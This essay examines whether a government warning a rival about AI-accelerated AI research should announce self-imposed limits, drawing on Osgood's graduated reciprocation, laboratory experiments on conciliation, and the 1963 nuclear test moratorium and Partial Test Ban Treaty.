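# Warning a rival about AI acceleration while announcing self-imposed limits and inviting it to match them

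## Why a warning about AI acceleration might be paired with restraint

AI acceleration is the speeding up of AI development because AI systems do a growing share of the research and engineering. A government that learns of it in its own country's laboratories has to decide what, if anything, to tell a rival state. It could disclose the acceleration as a warning, announce a limit on its own side's AI work at the same time, and invite the rival to take a comparable step. The limit is the restraint, which the government accepts without waiting for any agreement. The government that goes first is the initiator. Most discussion of the problem concerns the United States and China.

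The idea has Cold War precedents. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that hostile states reduce tension through small, announced concessions that grow if the other side reciprocates, a procedure called graduated reciprocation, or GRIT. In 1963 President Kennedy halted American nuclear tests in the atmosphere and said that the United States would not be the first to resume. No published proposal appears to apply GRIT by name to AI acceleration, so the strategy described here combines Osgood's procedure, the record of earlier moratoria, and the offers to slow down that AI companies have begun to make.

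### How far AI has sped up its own development

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes how AI acceleration builds on itself. A company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so the next, stronger model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves people less time to check a model before it helps build its successor. The end point would be recursive self-improvement (the "RSI" of the title), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable. AI acceleration can happen well short of that point, while people still choose every line of research and use AI to get through the work faster.

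Several of the published figures measure Claude's share of the work at Anthropic, not the speed of that work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the company was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Both figures are Anthropic's own measurements. A laboratory can automate most of its programming and gain little speed if programming was not the bottleneck. Anthropic reports such a bottleneck in code review, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computing, by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

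Anthropic's tests of research skill show similarly uneven results. When told to make a small training program run faster, Claude averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models for a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's move 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's own move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about a fifth of the time.

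The best evidence on speed comes from outside the company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's central estimate that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly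 twice as fast with help from AI*. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, so the process still depends on people.

The estimate of "about twice" deserves some caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). Staff estimates are far higher, with users of Anthropic's best internal model rating themselves around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI (The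 Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). If they are anywhere near right, most of that individual gain does not translate into faster model development.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for AI acceleration, with two conditions that Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must run, or the company must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to thezvi, the September document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible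 that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold, although most of the researchers concerned leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

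AI acceleration is real and probably large at one company, but it is not yet self-sustaining. METR examined only Anthropic. OpenAI has said it aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but that target doesn't measure its present speed.

A government would find it hard to time a warning. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened, as Zinner found by comparing the versions. Benchmark results also lag behind the research that produced them. The government can either warn early and ask its rival to believe a forecast, or wait for settled evidence and warn late.

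### What a rival can make of a bare warning

States have long found it hard to believe one another. In what international-relations scholars call a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up more exposed, though nobody wanted a fight. The dilemma arises because governments can see one another's capabilities better than one another's intentions. AI makes this problem worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are so entangled, and often so nearly identical, that a monitor couldn't tell them apart without prying into a state's military and economic secrets.

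In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. James Fearon gives reasons to think that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear power. Mueller's argument implies that this may not help, because a government that fears such a strike could attack first to prevent it. A warning is an attempt to change a rival's beliefs, but the sender cannot control what the rival comes to believe.

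The rival may hear the warning as a threat. "Our AI is speeding up our AI research" is hard to distinguish from "we are about to leave you behind", especially when the models have military uses. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, and presumes the targets are China and Iran. A Chinese official who has read the same reports has no reason to think an American warning is well meant. More spending, more espionage and, at the extreme, sabotage would all be understandable responses.

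Or the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. Goldstein, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China's interest in AI safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead. Analysts in Beijing can surely read American caution the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasts that call with METR's finding, published in November, that his company had doubled its pace. Days after the finding came out, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the spending extends through 2045, and a company can sincerely want everyone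 to slow down without wanting to do so alone, but outsiders could not tell such a company from an insincere one. Washington would have the added problem that President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call.

The initiator hopes the rival will treat the warning as unwelcome news and act on it, but the rival would already know some of it. 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) gave Chinese readers the 26% figure within a day of its release. A government would therefore have to add its official word or better evidence, and better evidence is risky to share. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision by saying that full disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap". He was referring to the causes of the speed-up, and was content to see the headline rate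 published. A government could also publish the rate and withhold the causes, but a suspicious reader can most easily dismiss a rate given without its causes. A rival that does believe the warning also learns that using AI to build AI works, which gives it a reason to do more of it.

### Four courses open to the initiator

The wording in the table is invented, to make the differences plain.

| Course | What the initiator might say | What the rival could check |
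|---|---|---|
| Silence | "We do not comment on the internal research of our companies." | Nothing beyond what leaks or what companies publish |
| A warning alone | "AI is now speeding up AI research in our laboratories, and we expect the pace to rise." | Whatever evidence comes with the statement |
| A conditional offer | "We will stop our largest training runs on the day you verifiably stop yours." | Nothing, until both sides have agreed |
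| A warning with restraint and an invitation | "AI is speeding up our research; for six months we will start no training run above a stated size, and if you take a comparable step we will extend the limit." | The limit itself, if the initiator has chosen one that outsiders can observe |

Staying silent protects secrets and has no downside at first, but it can leave each side guessing at the other's progress for a long stretch. Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection that includes Mueller's essay, considers such a stretch the most dangerous part of the race. On her account, even a bare warning does some good because it reduces the guessing. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, locates the danger in the speed of the race, which drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A warning alone does not reduce that speed. Both could be partly right, and if they are, there is a case for a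 message that informs the rival and also slows somebody down.

A conditional offer would slow both sides, but only after they had solved the hardest problem, which is verifying that each side complies. Anthropic made such an offer in June, when it said that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also explained that nobody should expect this soon, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and earlier verification regimes took decades to build. Until such a regime exists, the offer doesn't constrain its maker, so a sceptic will discount it.

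Restraint makes the warning more credible, because a government that only wanted to hold back its rival would not willingly accept limits that set back its own work. It can also partly substitute for evidence that the initiator dare not publish. Even without seeing how AI sped up the research, the rival can see another government give up something valuable because it believes this happened, and can ask its own scientists whether the belief is sound. Restraint probably does less to ease the rival's fear of a threat, since the initiator is still ahead when it pauses. But it does at least interrupt the advance that causes the alarm, and Mueller counts this kind of reassurance among the ways to avert a preventive attack. Finally, the invitation gives the rival a definite proposal to accept or refuse before anyone has drafted a treaty.

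Restraint may sacrifice too much of the initiator's lead. Suppose the rival would need nine months to reach the initiator's present capability, and AI acceleration lets the initiator move at twice the rival's pace. If the initiator carries on for three months, its lead grows from nine months to twelve. If it halts completely for that time, its lead shrinks to six. A partial limit would sacrifice less of the lead but would also be less convincing. Goldstein doubts that the American advantage is secure even without such a sacrifice, because it rests mainly on access to computing power, which China is determined to match.

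Anthropic cautions that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by a single laboratory would do little more than change which one leads. A government can partly address this by binding all its own companies at once, but it cannot bind foreign ones. The warning and the restraint may even work against each other, since the rival learns how valuable AI acceleration is just as it gets room to catch up.

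The rival may also do nothing. The initiator must then either continue to accept the disadvantages of a limit that nobody has matched or lift it publicly. A rival government that half suspected a threat could see that reversal as the start of a rapid push to accelerate AI development.

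## Graduated reciprocation: the procedure and the tests of it

Osgood wrote *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) for governments that might go first and get no reply. His title refers to two outcomes, an arms race that ends in war and one-sided disarmament that leaves a country at its enemy's mercy. Negotiation could not easily avoid both, because each government held back its concessions until the other had made some. Osgood looked instead at the arms race itself, which had grown without negotiation out of the security dilemma, as each side answered the other's weapons with more of its own. He thought the same mechanism could run backwards if one side took small steps to lower the tension and the other answered in kind. He called this "an arms race in reverse", as Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) recounts.

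A suspicious government can explain away almost any single concession. It may attribute a cut in weapons to budget problems, propaganda or weakness. Osgood reasoned that a long run of steps would be harder to explain away, especially if the initiator announced each one beforehand and then carried it out. Most of his rules follow from this reasoning, and the rest protect the initiator while it waits for the rival to change its mind.

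### Osgood's rules

Osgood reworded the rules over the years, but in substance they are these:

1. The initiator keeps its ability to retaliate. Osgood left the American nuclear deterrent alone, so that a rival who mistook restraint for weakness could not profit by attacking.
2. It announces each step publicly before taking it. A rival that knows what to expect can watch for it, and cannot easily put it down to accident.
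3. It presents each step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The rival then has a reason to consider the steps together, when any one of them might look too small to matter.
4. It invites the rival to reciprocate "in some form" but does not demand it. A demand would take both sides back to bargaining, and a rival that chooses its own reply does not seem to be giving way.
5. It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. This is how the rival learns that the initiator's announcements are reliable.
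6. It continues for a considerable time without a reply, even if trouble breaks out elsewhere. A suspicious government needs time to check what has happened and to argue about what to do.
7. It varies the fields and places in which it acts, using science, trade, culture and law as well as arms. No single part of its defences then carries all the risk.
8. It scales the risk of the next step to the response. A generous reply earns a bolder step and silence earns another small one, which limits what the initiator can lose.
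9. It answers exploitation firmly and narrowly. If the rival takes advantage of a step, the initiator cancels that advantage and goes on with the rest of the programme. Ignoring the exploitation would invite more of it, and wide retaliation would restart the spiral.

In his 1962 book, Osgood adds that the rival should not be able to predict an initiative before it is announced, presumably so that the rival cannot discount it in advance or claim to have forced it. He also insists on sincerity, because he expected both allies and enemies to see through a programme that was only for show.

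Under the sixth and eighth rules together, silence from the rival keeps the programme going but does not let it grow. The initiator would most want to know how long to tolerate that silence, and the phrase Clinton St. Quarterly quotes from the book, "a considerable time period", is too vague to settle it. Osgood seems to have become more cautious about a rival that does not cooperate. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. For an initiator that limits its AI work, that protection would mean keeping the chips and staff needed to resume.

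### How it differs from tit-for-tat and from gradualism

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy of reciprocation. A player cooperates on the first move, then copies the other player's previous move. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes how this rule won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, the second against 62 other strategies.

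Tit-for-tat and Osgood's strategy can both open with a friendly move. If the other side does not return it, a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating at once, whereas Osgood's initiator carries on for a while at the same low level of risk. This difference matters most in a rivalry that is already under way, because two players who copy each other and both competed last time will go on competing indefinitely. *Escalation and Deescalation*, a textbook chapter on conflict theory, compares this to a Sicilian vendetta, which continues until somebody takes a first step towards reconciliation.

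Copying also goes wrong when one side misreads the other. Axelrod and Robert Keohane, whom Crescenzi and colleagues quote, thought détente between Washington and Moscow collapsed partly because each side believed the other was taking advantage of its restraint. Osgood's patience allows for such mistakes but also makes cheating easier. How well patience works depends on the opponent. A more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in the second.

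A model of escalation in *Escalation and Deescalation*, adapted from the arms-race equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, gives a more exact picture of what a first step can do:

dP/dt = rO − uP + h

dO/dt = rP − uO + h

P is how coercively one side behaves, and O is how coercively its opponent behaves. Each side's coerciveness rises with its readiness to reciprocate the other side's coercion (r) and with its hostility (h), and falls with its inclination to de-escalate unprompted (u). If h is positive and u is larger than r, P and O both settle at h/(u − r), which is 10 with the chapter's values of r = 0.3, u = 0.8 and h = 5.

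If one side makes a single concession and its attitudes stay the same, its coerciveness drops and then drifts back up to 10. If it instead doubles its own u to 1.6 and keeps it there, it settles at about 4.6 and its opponent at about 8, although the opponent's attitudes have not changed. Lasting restraint therefore brings the other side down, but only part of the way, and leaves the initiator well below its rival. For both to come down equally, something has to change on the other side too. For instance, if hostility halves on both sides and u is 0.8 for each, both settle at 5. Osgood's announcements, invitations and long series of steps are an attempt to produce that kind of change. The equations illustrate his reasoning but do little to confirm it, since models of the Richardson type have had limited success in predicting what states do, as Crescenzi and colleagues point out.

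The sociologist Amitai Etzioni published a similar plan in the same year as Osgood and called it gradualism. The initiator begins with limited, largely symbolic gestures meant only to get the two sides communicating, and asks for nothing in return, whereas Osgood's initiator invites a reply from the first step. Limits on acquiring new weapons come later, followed by disarmament. Etzioni's opening requires less of the initiator and exposes it to less danger, but a rival who suspects a trick has less reason to be impressed by a gesture in which the initiator gives up nothing.

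### What happened in the laboratory

Most of the experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose in each round whether to cooperate or compete. A player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both compete than when both cooperate. In the usual test of GRIT, the participant believes the other player is real, but the experimenter has scripted that player's moves.

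Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick ran an early test in 1968 with an arms-race version of the game, in which the scripted opponent either matched the participant or went slightly further towards disarmament. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) reported on a more elaborate game of the same family, in which players could ask to inspect each other's armaments or launch a surprise attack. Both the matching opponent and the conciliatory one moved participants markedly towards disarmament, so this game gives no clear reason to prefer Osgood's approach to tit-for-tat. Less encouragingly, players used inspections to deceive, and some attacked first out of fear even when the attack had virtually no chance of success.

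Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, did the most systematic work. He reviewed the existing laboratory studies in 1978, judged them broadly favourable to Osgood, and then ran a series of experiments with a common design. Each game had 30 rounds. The scripted player cooperated half the time in the first ten, which set up a mild conflict, and every time in the last ten. The groups of participants differed mainly in what happened during the middle ten.

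His first question was whether going first is too dangerous. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 participants choose before the scripted player, after it or at the same moment. For some of them, the scripted player went on cooperating half the time in the middle rounds. For the others, it followed GRIT, announcing a conciliatory strategy and carrying it out with some retaliation. Even participants who chose second, and so could see a cooperative move and exploit it at no risk, cooperated more under GRIT than in the comparison group. The difference lasted into the final rounds, when the scripted player no longer retaliated. This result is directly relevant to a government that limits itself before its rival has done anything. But GRIT here combined announcements, conciliatory moves and retaliation, so the experiment cannot show which of these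 increased cooperation.

Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, came closer to isolating one of the rules. After the tenth round, 48 participants received one of two handwritten notes or no note. One note said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." The other said that the writer would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. Both notes produced more cooperation than no note, and the unconditional one produced more than the conditional one, especially in the last ten rounds, when the scripted player was easiest to exploit. Anthropic's conditional offer in June takes the form of the conditional note, the less effective of the two. But the unconditional note also gave a reason, which may have helped as much as the missing condition. With about sixteen people in each group, a modest difference could also be due to chance.

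*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) compared GRIT with tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. It first sorted 87 participants into cooperators and competitors, then matched them with a scripted player that used one of the three strategies in the middle ten rounds. Both types of participant responded cooperatively only to GRIT. This is the best laboratory evidence for Osgood, because it rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier results, that people are nice to anyone who is nice to them. The competitors are the nearest thing in these games to a suspicious rival, since they believed that people in general are more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race* (Stone, 1996) again found that the two types cooperated equally with GRIT, this time with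 40 participants and six choices per round instead of two.

The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, the opponent first punished participants and then turned conciliatory. Participants cooperated more at first when the opponent's punishment had equaled their own than when it had been heavier or lighter. The advantage soon faded, and an opponent who had not retaliated at all did about as well. Experimenters who added tit-for-tat to GRIT in a game with 120 participants found no benefit. Osgood's ninth rule may still be sound for states, which have much more to lose than players in a game, but the case for it rests more on prudence than on these results.

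These games barely tested several other rules. A prisoner's dilemma has only one field of action, so players couldn't vary the fields. Being patient for ten or twenty rounds is also a poor test of being patient through months of official silence. The experiments support announcing a step and taking it without conditions, but they can't show how large the step should be or when to give up.

### Whether states return each other's moves

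Political scientists have used events data to look for reciprocity between governments. They score each reported act of one state toward another on a scale from hostile to cooperative, which produces a numerical record of relations over time. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) applies this method to the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. It uses vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each state's present behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. It also follows six cooperative initiatives in detail, including Nixon's 1972 visit to China and Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests.

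Crescenzi and colleagues report that all three states in the study tended to return what they received, generally answering cooperation with cooperation. None of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment, which counts against the theory that only pressure produces concessions. The United States reciprocated more than the Soviet Union over the whole period, but it became less consistent over time while the Soviet Union became more consistent. Relations improved by what Goldstein and Freeman call "two steps forward, one step back". They predicted that the great powers would not return to major hostility, which looks much too hopeful today.

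The same study found strong inertia, in that much of what a government did towards a rival was what it had been doing already. Rajmaira and Ward, also writing in 1990, gave this more weight than Goldstein and Freeman had. They found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers. In their analysis, each relationship had a normal level of hostility or cooperation and returned to it after a crisis or a friendly gesture. If they are right, the effect of a single initiative will fade, much as that of a single concession does in Richardson's equations, and only a change in the normal level will last. Crescenzi and colleagues list several further studies that found no reciprocity, and describe the evidence as mixed.

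*Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), Joshua Goldstein's later article on the United States and China, argues that states reply in kind but usually return less than they received. His model suggests that this works nearly as well as full reciprocity in most prisoner's-dilemma situations, provided that both governments care enough about the future. An initiator should therefore expect a small, late reply and not mistake it for a refusal. The reply may also come in a different field, since William Dixon's analysis of Soviet-American relations, as summarised by Crescenzi and colleagues, found that Washington often answered military and cultural moves with moves of another kind.

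For Osgood this pattern is a reason to persist, but the initiator loses more by persisting when technology is moving fast. A government following its usual routine could easily take months to answer, and if the initiator had halted completely, its lead would shrink while it waited.

Russell Leng's study of interstate crises found that states reciprocate coercion more reliably than cooperation, so one provocation can undo several friendly steps. James Lebovic found that both superpowers were more willing to let a hostile act pass if cooperation had preceded it, which is close to what Osgood predicted. A record of small cooperative steps can make the next incident less dangerous, though it may not end the rivalry.

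### From student games to governments

A government that misjudges a rival can lose a war, whereas an undergraduate who misjudges a scripted opponent loses a few points. The government also has to answer to generals, legislators and allies, none of whom appear in the game. Participants see exactly what the other player did, but governments often have to guess, and two of them may disagree for years about which first failed to keep its word.

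The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. George Downs and colleagues, in an analysis that Crescenzi and colleagues describe, examined arms races in which at least one side would rather race, perhaps because domestic interests profit from it. Reciprocity does not help in this situation, which they call deadlock, because the rival has nothing to gain from mutual restraint, though negotiators may be able to change that by bringing in other issues. Chinese or American leaders who expected to win an AI race outright might well prefer to race, and if so, no number of well-executed steps by the other side would lead them to match one.

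What the conflict is about probably matters too. *Reaching for ripeness* (Barkat, 2019) found that conciliatory acts by one side produced less trust, and more suspicion about that side's motives, in conflicts over identity than in conflicts over resources. Rivalries between great powers usually involve both.

Defenders of Osgood can answer some of this. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. He concluded that the laboratory and international evidence agree that general reciprocity, with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition, is usually effective. The argument has some force because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The stakes in experiments are trivial, and historians studying real conflicts cannot control who does what, so a mistake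 in one kind of evidence is unlikely to recur in the other. Still, the two agree only on the broad strategy and do not establish that a government must follow Osgood's particular rules. Patchen also wrote before Rajmaira and Ward had questioned the international evidence.

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, raises an objection that is harder to answer. As Bidgood reports it, GRIT does not ensure that a rival who has behaved well so far will keep doing so when the stakes rise, and each successful exchange raises them. The eighth rule limits what the initiator can lose at any one step, but a patient cheat could exploit it by returning the small steps and waiting for a large one. The temptation would be greatest for a government that thought a few months of unopposed progress could be decisive. A thirty-round game with constant payoffs cannot test whether a rival would cheat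 once the stakes had risen.

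## The 1963 test moratorium and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

Advocates of graduated reciprocation have long pointed to the summer of 1963 as evidence that it can work between governments. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy said that the United States would hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none. Eight weeks later, on 5 August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Americans usually call the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

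In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) published 65 American records showing that the link between the speech and the treaty was more complicated than their close timing suggests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had rejected almost the same treaty the previous August, and Kennedy had already tried another gesture in January without success.

### The pause in January

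By the start of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating for more than four years. Their joint moratorium on all nuclear tests, which began in 1958, had ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The main obstacle to a complete ban was inspection. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Khrushchev thought the teams would be spies.

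Khrushchev softened his position on inspections after the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three a year, because he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to settle for two to four. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy explained in his reply, the *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that eight to ten was itself a concession, down from twelve to twenty, and that he had hoped Khrushchev would raise his figure in return. Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he thought inspection unnecessary and had accepted it only to get an agreement. Both leaders believed they had already made a concession and that the other should make the next one.

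Kennedy and Khrushchev made some progress on "black boxes", sealed seismic stations on each other's territory that would record tremors automatically. Khrushchev had proposed three sites in the Soviet Union. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the main earthquake zones, where the stations would be most useful for telling earthquakes from explosions, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. But American scientists did not think the boxes could replace inspectors.

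On 26 January, while negotiators were meeting in New York and Washington, Kennedy postponed the underground tests due in Nevada. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he said that the United States was keeping its ability to resume testing "at any time" and that he had no intention of accepting another indefinite moratorium. He said he would "act accordingly" if the talks could not produce a workable agreement.

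The pause was a courtesy to the negotiators, and it came with a warning. Kennedy did not invite the Soviet Union to pause its own tests or say what he would do if it did. Khrushchev's only useful reply was to concede more on inspections, where he felt he had already conceded enough. The pause also covered the kind of test that, by the Americans' own reasoning, was hardest for other countries to detect.

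The talks broke down over the number of inspections allowed each year. Kennedy had authorised his chief negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not discuss more than three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

Part of the dispute came from a mistake by US Air Force analysts, who concluded from a series of underground tests in 1958 that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than anyone had thought. Each extra earthquake might conceal a test, so American officials wanted more inspections. The analysts' work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. When Vela, a Pentagon research programme, published better data in 1962, Soviet diplomats argued that the new figures made inspectors unnecessary.

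Better seismology could not remove all of Khrushchev's reasons for resisting inspection. His fear of spying had some basis, because American officials had talked of inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. He also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Vaynman and Volpe foresee the same obstacle in monitoring AI.

### From the June speech to the signing

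In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer. In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, jointly proposed to him in a letter that senior representatives take over the discussions. Newspapers reported that the two were now considering about 30 inspections in total, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev hinted that he might withdraw the two or three he had offered, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Secret correspondence continued through the spring, and Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, met Khrushchev privately to help him and Kennedy get past the dispute over the number of inspections. The leaders eventually agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow.

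Kennedy announced the Moscow talks and his pledge on nuclear testing in the same speech, so the pledge did not bring about the talks. Most of the speech, *American University Commencement* (1963), asked Americans to reconsider their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. Near the end, he declared that the United States "does not propose to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere so ..." and added, "We will not be the first to resume."

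The pledge took effect at once and did not depend on the talks in Moscow. It had no end date, and Kennedy said that it was no substitute for a binding treaty. The condition applied to every other country, so a French or Chinese test in the atmosphere would have released him just as a Soviet one would. The pledge was much easier to answer than the January statement, because Khrushchev could meet the condition by not testing in the atmosphere, without admitting an inspector or conceding an argument.

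The first Soviet responses were warm. *Izvestia*, the Soviet government newspaper, printed the speech in full the next day, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. A Soviet official told a CIA informant that it had improved the prospects for a test ban. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers five days after the speech, and the Soviet Union agreed not to test in the atmosphere during the treaty negotiations. Within ten days the two governments had also agreed on the "hotline", a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington.

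These responses are not equally strong evidence of reciprocation. Kennedy had mentioned the hotline in his speech as an existing proposal, so the new mood at most helped to finish that negotiation. The bomber halt fits Osgood's expectation that a rival may respond in a different area, but both countries were coming to rely more on missiles, so Khrushchev may have given up little. The halt in atmospheric testing is the clearest matching step, though it too would have been easy so soon after a long series of tests.

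Khrushchev's important move was a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, in which he accused the West of using inspections as a cover for espionage and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such a ban needed no inspectors, so the dispute over their number no longer mattered. The Western governments had proposed similar limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had refused to consider one until the late spring of 1963.

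He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The United States did not want one because State Department officials feared that it would divide the Western allies and look like acceptance of the division of Germany.

The talks in Moscow opened on 15 July, with Averell Harriman negotiating for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain. They first asked for a complete ban. Khrushchev refused all inspections, including those he had accepted in December, so the negotiators turned to a draft limited treaty that the two Western governments had given him the previous August. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two disagreements over that draft. The Americans wanted it to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and to include a right to withdraw. On 17 July they gave up the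 provision for peaceful explosions in exchange for the right to withdraw.

The negotiators then disagreed over how to word the right to withdraw. Washington, with China in mind, wanted to mention nuclear explosions by other countries. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would not sign anything that seemed aimed at a fellow communist state. They settled on allowing a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. In the closing communiqué, the three governments promised only to consult their allies about the non-aggression pact.

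The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after they had begun. They worked quickly because most of the text had been written eleven months earlier and Khrushchev had dropped the demand for a complete ban. After the signing on 5 August, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### What the pledge cost, and how each side could check it

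Kennedy gave up very little in the short run. American tests in the Pacific had ended on 3 November 1962, seven months before the speech, and a new series in the atmosphere would have needed months of preparation. Together the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so scientists on both sides had much data to study.

In the longer run the pledge probably suited the United States. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that the country was ahead in small, powerful weapons. A ban limited to the atmosphere would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the negotiations, writes that the Soviets had resisted exempting underground tests partly because they thought the Americans and British would be better at them.

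The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought a ban would have significant drawbacks. They told McNamara in April 1963 that the United States could stay ahead only by testing energetically "in all environments". They also believed that the Soviet Union, which had exploded a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961, was ahead in very large bombs, and that a ban on atmospheric tests would make it harder for the United States to catch up. In August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries.

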